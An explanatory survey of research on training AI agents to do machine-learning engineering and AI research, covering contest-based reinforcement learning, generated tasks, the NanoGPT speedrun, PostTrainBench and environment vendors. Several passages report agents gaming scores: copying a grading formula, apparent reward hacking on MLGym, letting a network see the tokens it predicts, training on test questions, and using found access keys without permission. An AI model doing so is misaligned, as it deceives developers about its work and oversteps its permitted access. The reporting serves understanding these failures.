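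Their correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, divided by the average running time in the batch. The eleven running times in the example average about 1.8 minutes, so a quick result has a weight of 0.55 and the slow one 5.5. The total pushes become 1.65 and 5.5, which restores the ratio between the two advantages.

The estimate holds if a fixed share of the sandboxes works on each kind of program. If every sandbox instead starts a randomly chosen program as soon as it finishes the last, it will complete both kinds equally often in the long run. Slow programs are still at a disadvantage, because their results arrive after the quick ones have changed the model and because some of them hit the time limit. Weighting by running time does not fully solve either problem. In the pizza contest, the corrected training found gradient boosting, a slower method that combines many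 small decision trees and scored higher than logistic regression, but average running times still tended to fall.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* takes nearly the opposite approach to unequal running times and trains agents for high reward per unit of time. This suits a developer who wants to run many short experiments, while Yang's correction is better for getting the best final model.

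### Partial credit and the comparison with Claude

A small model's programs often fail before they produce any predictions, so the test score alone gives it little to learn from. Yang and colleagues therefore had an unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-3B insert progress messages into each program, such as a line that prints "loaded data" once the data is in memory. A program that fails scores −10, plus 0.1 for each message it prints. One that imports its libraries, loads the data and builds a model, but crashes during training, would score −9.7. A working program gets its real test score, generally between −1 and 1. The team used a separate copy to insert the messages because a model that wrote its own could earn credit for steps it had skipped.

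With partial credit, average scores rose faster, and fewer training runs ended without a working program. Partial credit also gave the model an incentive to load the training data. In a contest to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's mood, a model trained without partial credit copied the contest's scoring formula into its program and used it to search the tweets, without using any machine learning.

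The team trained a separate copy of the model for each of 12 contests, which took one to three days each on eight A100 GPUs. They compared the best of 128 final programs with the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Claude ran for 24 hours in AIDE, a program that keeps a tree of solutions and prompts the model to draft, debug or improve them. The small model did 22% better on average.

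The paper reports that the small model had the best result of all the systems in eight contests, but its table of scores shows seven. The small model did better than Claude in nine, including one where Claude never made a valid submission. Its error in a leaf-classification contest was 0.124, compared with Claude's 0.436, but in a contest on matching patent phrases it scored only 0.527 to Claude's 0.805.

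The comparison favours the small model in several ways. It trained on the test score of the same contest the team evaluated it on, and the team picked its best program by that score. Claude never had this feedback, because AIDE chooses its submission using part of the training data. The small model also used 192 to 576 GPU-hours per contest, and the team left out contests in which it could not write a working program before training. The study shows that a weak model can improve a great deal at one contest through practice. It doesn't test whether practice on some contests helps with others, which the team names as future work.

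### Generating tasks from public datasets

To teach a general skill, a developer needs hundreds of tasks, and writing them by hand is expensive. *ML-AutoResearch*, by researchers at Princeton, Arizona State and Microsoft, automates the work. It defines a task as

T = (q, d, C, V),

where *q* is the description of the problem, *d* the dataset, *C* the starter code and *V* the evaluator, which turns any submission into a number. The agent may submit several times within a fixed number of turns, and only its best score counts.

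GPT-5, the "teacher" model, suggested 1,000 topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables or grouping sentences by meaning. For each topic, it wrote a description and named a dataset. The pipeline then searched Hugging Face's public collection for the closest real dataset and dropped 86 topics that had no good match. GPT-5 wrote the starter code and the evaluator using a few example rows from the dataset, so that its code would fit the actual columns.

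Many of these tasks did not work at first, so the pipeline had GPT-5 attempt each one. If the attempt crashed or produced no finite score, the pipeline randomly chose whether to send GPT-5 the error message for a repair or have it rewrite the code from scratch. The choice was random because repairing every time can preserve a bad design, while restarting every time throws away useful work. The pipeline discarded tasks that failed repeatedly. Of the 914 tasks with a valid dataset, 555 remained.

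The check shows only that a task runs and returns a number. It doesn't establish that the number measures what the description asks for, or that an agent can't cheat. The surviving tasks vary in difficulty. In up to 256 attempts per task, GPT-5 always beat the starter code on 175 tasks, sometimes on 185 and never on 123. It produced no valid solution on the remaining 72.

GPT-5 produced about 34,000 of those attempts, and the team kept about 17,000 as training data after removing weak results and attempts too long for the smaller models to read in full. They then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights to imitate these. The team did not use reinforcement learning but suggests it as the next step.

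On MLGym, imitation training raised the three models' combined scores by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%, in order of size. Much of the gain came from finishing tasks more often. Over three runs of each of the 13 tasks, the 8-billion-weight model produced valid results in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 afterwards. The 14-billion-weight model improved from 29 valid runs to 38, though its average score in the video game Breakout fell from 48 to 40.

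Some of the MLGym results look like reward hacking. The 14-billion-weight model's three runs on CIFAR-10 have a mean accuracy of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.577, with one run invalid. Those figures fit two runs at 100% accuracy and one counted as zero. For image captions, a mean of 0.760 and a standard deviation of 0.416 fit two perfect scores and one of 0.28. A small agent is very unlikely to have trained a classifier that never makes a mistake, or a captioner that matches the human captions word for word. More probably, it found the answers or a fault in the grading. The choice of training data may have encouraged this, because a filter that keeps GPT-5's highest-scoring attempts also keeps any that scored highly by cheating.

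The gains on MLAgentBench, described above, are larger and look more plausible. The 14-billion-weight model's combined score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, although its three runs ranged from 0.207 to 0.584. The team found no eight-word sequences shared between the training tasks and either benchmark. Imitating a weaker teacher's attempts at the same tasks, those of Qwen3-32B, also helped, with gains of about 3% on MLGym.

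### How many attempts a GPU budget buys

Imitation avoids slow attempts because every student can train on the same teacher's work. Reinforcement learning needs new attempts from the current model. The table shows what eight GPUs can do in a day if each attempt occupies one GPU.

| | One-minute attempts | One-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 11,520 | 192 |
| Comparisons between 8 attempts | 1,440 | 24 |
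| Comparisons between 64 attempts | 180 | 3 |
| Updates using 128 attempts each | 90 | 1.5 |
| Successes at a pass rate of 2% | About 230 | About 4 |

A developer would need more than two months for 100 updates of 128 attempts each if every attempt took an hour, and just over a day if every attempt took a minute. These figures exclude the time the model spends writing its programs, which also requires GPUs.

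Processor cores and memory, as well as GPUs, limit how many programs can run at once. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient*, each program gets two cores and 16 GB of memory, so running a batch of 128 at once takes 256 cores and about 2,000 GB. The study also stops most programs after ten minutes, which rules out many methods that win contests.

A developer can run more attempts on the same hardware by dividing each GPU, but the agent is then limited to small experiments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives each attempt an hour on one-seventh of an H200, so eight GPUs could handle 1,344 attempts a day.

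### Training on very small datasets

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that running time in these tasks depends mostly on the size of the dataset, and shortened it by using less data. Their 60 source tasks from MLE-bench contain about 4 million examples each on average, and a typical program takes 196 seconds to run. Deleting most of the examples would change the test set and make the human leaderboard meaningless, so they generated new tasks with 50 to 200 examples. Programs for these take 14 seconds.

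Language models generate the tasks. One model extracts the structure of a source task and applies it to a new subject. For example, it turned a contest on identifying animals in photographs into a task on grading road damage in blurred images. A second model writes code that draws 147 artificial road images and labels them by a hidden rule, based on features such as the sharpness of edges. It also trains several simple solutions, whose scores help set the medal thresholds. Other models write the grader and the instructions. Of 1,200 initial tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks, and the team used 848 for training and 64 for validation.

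The reward adds up fixed amounts for each stage the agent reaches:

| Stage | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | Up to 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Better than the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Bronze | 0.2 |
| Silver | 0.2 |
| Gold | 0.1 |

A correctly formatted attempt that reaches bronze therefore scores 0.7. When the team rewarded only format and gold, the largest model won half as many medals after training, because it almost never reached gold and so had almost nothing to learn from.

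Each attempt can run up to 20 programs. Running all 20 takes 65 minutes with the original data, at 196 seconds per program, and just under five minutes with the small datasets, at 14 seconds. Training lasted 100 updates, each with four attempts at each of 16 tasks. If every attempt used all 20 programs, running them on eight GPUs would take about 36 days with the original data and less than three with the small datasets.

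The team trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO and tested them on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, using the real, full-sized data. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 source tasks.

| Model | Medals before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
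| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report gains over imitation of 20.3% to 66.9%, but these amount to a difference of one or two contests. The results also depend on the program that organises the agent's work. After training, the largest model's medal count rose from four to six with a program called AIRA but stayed at three with another, AIDE. The broadest evidence comes from 62 further Kaggle contests, where the largest model placed ahead of about 29% of competitors on average before training and about 39% after. With AIDE, it gained less than three percentage points on those contests.

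Reinforcement learning does not always improve on imitation. In *MLExpert* (2026), imitation raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 62.1%, and ordinary GRPO then lowered it to 56.1%. A method that learns from feedback on shorter stretches of an attempt, instead of giving the whole attempt one score, did better than imitation, and even two simplified versions of it reached 65.2% and 66.7%. Imitation also helped far more in that study than in Zhou's, so Zhou's 60 examples from Claude may have been too few for a fair comparison.

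### Predicting results instead of running programs

Another way to save time is to predict a program's output instead of running it. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on records of 497,056 programs. Given a program and a description of the data, it predicts the output, including any error message and the score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs in the 17 contests it had trained on, and for 53.3% in three contests it had not seen. It was worst at predicting timeouts, the failures that take the most time.

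The team used these predictions to guide an agent whose weights did not change. The agent skipped real runs when the predictor was confident of the outcome, which cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40% with broadly similar results. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a predictor in place of real runs during reinforcement learning. That could greatly reduce the computation needed for each attempt, but the agent may learn to write programs that the predictor overrates. A developer would need regular real runs to detect this.

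### What models learn from these tasks

For small models, much of the improvement is in debugging. Of the programs in Ko and colleagues' records, all written by open Qwen models, 52% crashed and another 7% ran out of time. In *ML-AutoResearch*, untrained models often repeated useless edits until they had no turns left. After training, the models usually got out of such loops, and their failures more often came from submitting results in the wrong format.

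Models also learn which methods suit a problem. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, Yang's model first used the difference in length between the answers, and later added word counts and average word length. The model learned these standard techniques only for that contest.

Using feedback is a more general skill. Yang and colleagues had their model spend half of its training attempts improving an earlier solution, which led to better final results in 10 of the 12 contests. Zhou's largest model won more medals when it was allowed more turns, up to 30. With more than 30 it did worse, because the record of its work no longer fit in its context window and it began to repeat itself.

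The small datasets that make training practical also limit what a model can learn. When every program finishes in seconds, the model gets no practice in deciding whether a ten-hour run is worthwhile. Large training runs also have problems that don't occur with 150 examples, such as data that doesn't fit in memory or a fault that appears only after many hours.

A fixed score also doesn't penalise a method that works only on one dataset. As in the classifier task, somebody else has chosen the question and the measure of success. Generating tasks automatically doesn't change this, because the teacher makes those choices before the student starts.

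*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* leaves more choices to the agent. Its 242 training tasks come from published machine-learning papers. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and must reproduce it, usually by designing a smaller version of the experiment that fits into an hour. The agent therefore has to decide which parts of the experiment matter most, although the question still comes from the paper. Judging the result is harder than ranking predictions, and the team chose well-known papers partly so that people could more easily rate the agent's work.

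## Finding faster and better ways to train a small model

In the tasks described so far, an agent has to speed up one operation or fit one dataset. Several groups instead ask agents to improve the way a language model is trained, which is closer to what researchers at AI companies do. They use small models because an agent can then test a change in minutes or hours. In most of this work the agent's own weights stay fixed, but two of the studies below also train a model to do the research better.

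### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants start from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and train on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The clock stops when the loss on held-out text reaches 3.28. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. At a loss of 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants may change the network, the code and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The code for every record is public, so the next contestant can build on it.

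In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the whole history of records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, METR rated each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast. One of these ideas gained 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. Muon, an optimiser that METR rated a breakthrough, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

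Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of the ideas behind them as deep. One agent, Locus, fused several operations into a single kernel. Another, Station, changed the training schedule and found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR adds that the four records look much like recent human ones, so they are weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people do.

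The history also contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computation the agents used or how closely people directed them. A trick that helps a model with 124 million weights may not help one a thousand times larger. Agents may also have seen the winning ideas in their training data. METR later found direct evidence of this when it started Claude Opus 4.7 from an old five-minute record. The model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* avoids the question of originality by testing whether agents can reproduce known improvements. For each of 19 records, agents get the program behind the previous record, with optional hints, and try to recreate the improvement.

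The contest has continued since METR's analysis. METR counted 82 records by April 2026, and by July the best time was faster than any that METR's agents had achieved.

### The expenditure horizon

METR ran those agents to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. In July 2026, it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress on a problem. People make more progress than the agent only on budgets above the horizon. The measure assumes that agents make quick gains and then slow down, while people's progress per dollar falls less.

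To measure the human effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. The results implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This rate stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to about one and a half.

METR tested agents by giving six models the program that set record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the GPUs. METR then measured the agents' programs again, because timings are noisy and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

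Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300. For that amount, it gained about 1.3%, as much as people would at $2,500 per 1%. For the full $10,000, people would have gained about 4%, compared with the agent's 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300.

These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of spending in most agent runs. METR expects a cheaper set-up to cut the cost without adding much to the total gain.

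The contest's maintainer also reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by timing each training step. He rejected changes that worked only for this exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents improved a program that people had already worked on for about 1,650 hours, but only by as much as one or two typical human records.

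### Longer runs and newer models

Other groups have let agents run their own experiments for longer. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs it and keeps changes that lower the loss. METR cites the resulting speed-ups to nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, as one example of agents contributing to AI research.

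The start-up Recursive claims to have gone further on the same problem. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published on 11 June 2026, describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. The system follows many lines of research at once. The company claims the best results on three benchmarks: training a small model within a fixed budget, the NanoGPT speedrun and GPU kernels.

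BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives Recursive's figures for NanoChat, the fixed-budget task. The task measures loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of text when the model's predictions are used to compress it. Recursive reports 0.9109, a 2.8% improvement on the autoresearch community's best result of 0.9372. Starting from a plain Transformer at 1.059, its system reached 0.9344, which also beats the community's result. These are the company's own claims, and it has a commercial interest in them. Recursive describes its goal as self-improving superintelligence and, according to Amazon, has signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business. What the results show about the system's ability also depends on how many experiments it ran and how much it spent.

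Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 models and publishes the agents' full records. The runs used a variant called the optimiser speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings (Bakouch, *the era of (auto) research*, 2026). The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, so a method that needs fewer steps wins even if each step takes longer.

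The agents started at 3,290 training steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds and reach an average loss slightly below the target, which made a lucky pass very unlikely.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human result |
|---|---|---|
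| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 took 8.7 days to get there. Most models found similar ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after one bad run, or counted a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea. Strong models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed old changes that no longer helped, and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but improved it together.

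None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Even without internet access, a model can use what it learned from papers during training, so the scores partly measure how well it recalls and combines known ideas. The ranking is also uncertain, because two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started three runs and continued the best. Kimi K3's result came from Prime Intellect's own agent software, and the model reached only 2,974 steps with its developer's software. Still, the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far larger than this noise, so METR's results for models up to Opus 4.8 probably understate what newer ones can do.

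### Training a model to have better research ideas

Developers could try to improve the ideas themselves with reinforcement learning. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that turns an idea in plain English into an experiment with a score. A language model writes ten versions of the code change and can revise each one up to twice if it does not fit the existing program. The system sends the first version that fits to a GPU cluster, which runs it and returns the result.

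Code quality also affects the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% of them ran successfully on one research problem and 90% on the other. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, only 42% and 78% did.

One problem was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each idea got 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs, and its score was 1 divided by the final loss. The other was to improve on GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method explained earlier, for training a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out problems. The team locked the evaluation code. In the speedrun, it also made the model predict one token at a time, because agents had several times during development changed the network so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

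The team first tried evolutionary search, with the models' weights fixed. Each round produced 50 ideas for the mathematics problem or 80 for the speedrun. After the first round, the team used half the prompts to show the model earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code and ask for variations or combinations. It used the other half to show the model a random sample of past ideas and ask for something different. The share of variations grew over time.

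| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea within ten rounds | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result is the best from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem, and the speedrun figure is the public record from December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning mathematics method by removing two parts of GRPO and then carefully tuning the settings. Claude Opus 4.5 found the best speedrun program, which combined changes to the network with tuned settings and an average of the weights saved during training. Opus 4.5 was the only one of the three models that kept improving with more rounds. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of these ideas help larger models.

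They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, to propose ideas. The reward for each idea was its experiment's score, or 0 if it failed to run. Each update compared 256 ideas for the mathematics problem or 128 for the speedrun. Running 128 speedrun experiments at once takes 1,024 GPUs.

Mean accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.3% to 34.3% in 40 rounds, and the mean speedrun score rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 rounds. But the best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The model increasingly repeated two easy speedrun ideas, replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another and averaging saved weights. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run.

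Even the rise in the average may not mean that the ideas got better. A speedrun idea that only matches the starting code, with a loss of 3.255, scores 0.307. If every working idea did that, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The same calculation for mathematics gives 53% and 71%. Fewer failures could therefore explain the whole improvement. The paper also states the speedrun gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers appear to be 1 divided by the average scores, which include zeros for failures, rather than the average loss of the ideas that ran.

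The scoring rule gave the model little reason to look for a discovery. The best speedrun idea from the search had a loss of 3.1407, which earns a reward of 0.318. Suppose 80 of 128 ideas run and nearly all of those match the starting code's loss. GRPO gives each matching idea an advantage of about +0.77, the best idea about +0.85 and each idea that fails to run about −1.29. A major improvement is therefore reinforced only about 10% more than a harmless change, while an ambitious idea that fails is strongly discouraged. Rewarding only the gain over the starting code would separate major improvements from harmless changes much more clearly, as milestone scores did in kernel training.

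The result therefore counts against this set-up more than against reinforcement learning in general. The team trained one model with one algorithm and one prompt per problem. The comparison between search and training is also uneven, because the search used stronger models and showed them earlier results. But reinforcement learning went through more speedrun ideas, about 8,700 compared with 800 for each search. The team briefly tried adding past results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped when none of these brought clear early gains.

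The difference between the average and the best idea matters because a discovery has to be made only once. A team looking for a better optimiser can discard 127 bad ideas and keep the good one, whereas a company that wants a model to fix a thousand bugs needs most attempts to succeed. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 128 is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If training then raises the mean by one point but cuts the standard deviation from two points to one, the expected best idea falls from 5.2 points above the old mean to 3.6, even though the average idea is better.

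### Post-training as a task

The mathematics problem is a narrow case of post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can, on their own, post-train a model for a wider range of skills. An agent gets a base model, which has had no post-training, and a benchmark to improve it on. The agent has ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice.

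In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at programming. Gemma had solved none of the first 20 problems it tried. The agent found a dataset, wrote a training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. It then used its remaining time to train on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Claude cost $4.62.

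The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (score of the official models − score of the base models),

where the official models are the developers' own post-trained versions. Benchmarks on which ordinary post-training helps least therefore count most. Competition mathematics and science get about 22% of the weight each, and function calling gets about 7%.

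Scores have risen quickly since the first results in March 2026, when the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best score of 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists newer results and introduces a system that plans its training methods using a library of more than 300 papers. The system changes one part of the process at a time to isolate the cause of each gain.

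| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with *TrainExplorer* | 39.0% |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1% |

GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, so *TrainExplorer* added more than seven points without changing the agent's weights. The base models scored 18.1% without any further training. Base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, which is why these models score 8.5% on a science test where guessing would give 25%. Much of the early agents' improvement may therefore have come from training the models to answer in the right format.

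The official models are also an imperfect comparison. Their developers used thousands of GPU-hours to make them useful for many purposes, while the agent has to raise only one score and can measure its progress on the target benchmark as it works. With that narrower goal, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading a model that was already post-trained, and using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A language model checks each run for forbidden training data or a substituted model, and a run that breaks these rules gets the base model's score.

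### Training one agent to train other models

Reinforcement learning on PostTrainBench would take a lot of compute, because each comparison of eight full attempts takes up to 80 GPU-hours. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents by imitation instead. They built 281 post-training tasks from datasets in recent research papers and from a public evaluation platform. They kept only tasks on which the scores of GPT-5-mini and a small base model differed by at least ten percentage points, so that each task left room for improvement.

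Stronger models then attempted the tasks for up to five hours each. The team discarded attempts that involved cheating or bad habits, or that failed to improve the target model. One common fault was training a model without teaching it when to stop writing. The remaining 324 attempts became training data for two open Qwen models.

The larger model, with 35 billion weights, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, and the smaller, with 9 billion, rose from 7.7% to 16.5%. Before training, the larger model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. On a shorter version of the test, the trained model scored 53.3 with both filters, compared with 30.7 when the team filtered only for bad habits and 26.1 when it filtered only for results.

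The trained agent scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got 27.8% under the same conditions. However, the agents had less searching to do than under the official conditions, because Gao and colleagues had already downloaded datasets that other models had used in published runs. The researchers also don't describe checking whether their 281 tasks overlap with the seven target benchmarks.

The agent remained weak at training models for competition mathematics. The stronger models had rarely improved a base model on hard mathematics, so few such attempts passed the filter for the agent to imitate. It was also weak at creative writing, where large gains often come from having a stronger model write the training examples. Its training data did not include that method. The models it trains are much smaller than itself, and Gao and colleagues have not yet used it to train its own successor.

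## The companies that build research environments for AI developers

In most of the training studies described so far, research teams built environments for their own papers. The leading AI developers need many more tasks, which they write in-house or buy from suppliers. By January 2026, more than 35 companies had been founded to sell environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nearly all of these companies had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

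Some of these companies build copies of websites, and others specialise in software engineering. Preference Model, a San Francisco start-up on Kourabi and Patel's list, is unusual in describing its business as automating AI research.

### Preference Model

Preference Model's chief executive, Jennifer Zhou, previously worked at Anthropic and the payments company Stripe. Her co-founder, Ning Cao, came from Datology, which prepares training data for AI models. According to the company's job advertisements, members of the founding team built data infrastructure and datasets for Claude on Anthropic's data team. The company announced on 7 October 2026 that it had raised $16 million in a round led by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Preference Model*, a profile on the job site Simplify.

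The company claims to have built environments for several leading developers but doesn't name them in its advertisements. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies. That pattern and the founders' background make Anthropic a plausible customer, but they are not evidence of a contract.

Preference Model tells job applicants that it is "building automated ML research engineering" and that environments are its first step, but on an undated copy of its website it promises environments for "real-world use cases" in general and doesn't mention AI research. The company may have changed its plan, or it may think that automating research appeals more to engineers than to customers.

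Preference Model's advertisement for its machine-learning role is the most explicit about the company's goal. The new employee will teach leading models "to do the work of an ML engineer or researcher at a frontier lab", and customers will use the finished environments in their production training runs. An earlier version, *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026), gave the goal as "to automate machine learning".

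Applicants should be able to read research papers and turn them into verifiable tasks. For example, if a paper introduces an optimiser that trains a small model in fewer steps, an environment builder could give the agent the old training code and a step limit, and score it on the final loss. The agent would practise writing the optimiser, running it and finding faults, but not choosing the question or the measure of success.

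For its software role, Preference Model wants environments for the parts of software engineering that require judgement, because it thinks models already handle narrow coding tasks well. Such environments could also help with research, since researchers spend much of their day maintaining code.

Preference Model also trains models on its own environments to check their quality and to find skills that its tasks don't cover. This checks quality better than measuring only how often a model passes, because training can reveal cheats that a few test attempts would miss. For this work, the company asks for experience in post-training models with at least 7 billion weights. If it tests its environments on models of about that size, it may miss cheats that only a customer's much stronger model would find. In the same advertisement, the company expresses an interest in models that can train themselves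 on tasks they are bad at.

### What the company wants from a kernel environment

For its kernel role, Preference Model says an environment should cover a hard or specialised area in which current models do badly. The task should require real features of the hardware, such as tiling or copying data while the processor is still calculating. The company also likes unusual hardware and simulators such as gem5, which imitates a processor in detail.

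Each environment needs a respected reference implementation to beat. The company's examples are cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations; FFTW, which splits signals into frequencies; and OpenSSL, which handles encryption. Engineers have tuned these libraries for years, so they are much harder to beat than the eager PyTorch code that several of the kernel studies used as a baseline. Matching the speed of cuBLAS is therefore better evidence that a model has learned something useful than beating eager PyTorch, which may only require fusing a few operations.

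The scoring must be deterministic, meaning the same kernel always gets the same score, but timings on a real GPU vary from run to run. A simulator avoids this by counting processor cycles, though it runs far more slowly than the hardware and may imitate it imperfectly. The company also wants scoring that a model can pass only by writing the kernel, and Dr. Kernel had to add a check for this.

One design should also produce many different tasks. A matrix-multiplication environment, for example, could vary the matrix sizes, the number format and the processor. The builder has to match the tasks' difficulty to a specified model.

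This list covers more than AI research. FFTW and OpenSSL mostly run on ordinary processors, and faster encryption doesn't speed up a training run. The kernel team is probably teaching low-level programming in general, with AI kernels as one use. Preference Model's *RL Environments Engineer (remote, contractor)* specifically advertises work on kernels for inference, which means running a trained model. Faster inference would speed up reinforcement learning directly, because the model has to generate every attempt before the grader can score it.

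### Karotte

In October 2026, Preference Model released Karotte, an open-source framework for building environments that resist reward hacking. According to Simplify, the company treats graders as an "attack surface", the computer-security term for the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. Karotte's default settings are meant to make the sandbox secure. The company reportedly tests its graders over millions of training attempts.

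Defaults matter because someone who builds hundreds of environments will sometimes forget a precaution. A framework could, for example, keep test data and graders outside the agent's sandbox unless the builder chose otherwise.

However, a sandbox cannot correct a badly chosen score. Lazy optimisation in kernel training broke no rules, and the remedy was a different reward formula. Training the same model in the same environments with and without Karotte would show whether it makes the model cheat less often. Without such a test, the only evidence that Karotte prevents reward hacking comes from the company and from profiles that repeat its claims.

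The framework is open source, so other companies can use it to protect their own environments. Preference Model sells the tasks, which remain private.

### The developers' own teams

OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people to build environments, but their job advertisements don't name AI research as a target. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* lists nine areas for the wider team, including coding, computer use, long tasks, factual accuracy and taste. The new employee will build environments and help decide what goes into OpenAI's largest training runs.

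OpenAI does mention five earlier benchmarks by people in this role. Two concern AI research: MLE-bench, the collection of Kaggle contests, and PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. So the staff know how to build research tasks, but OpenAI presents both benchmarks as evaluations and doesn't say whether it has trained models on similar tasks.

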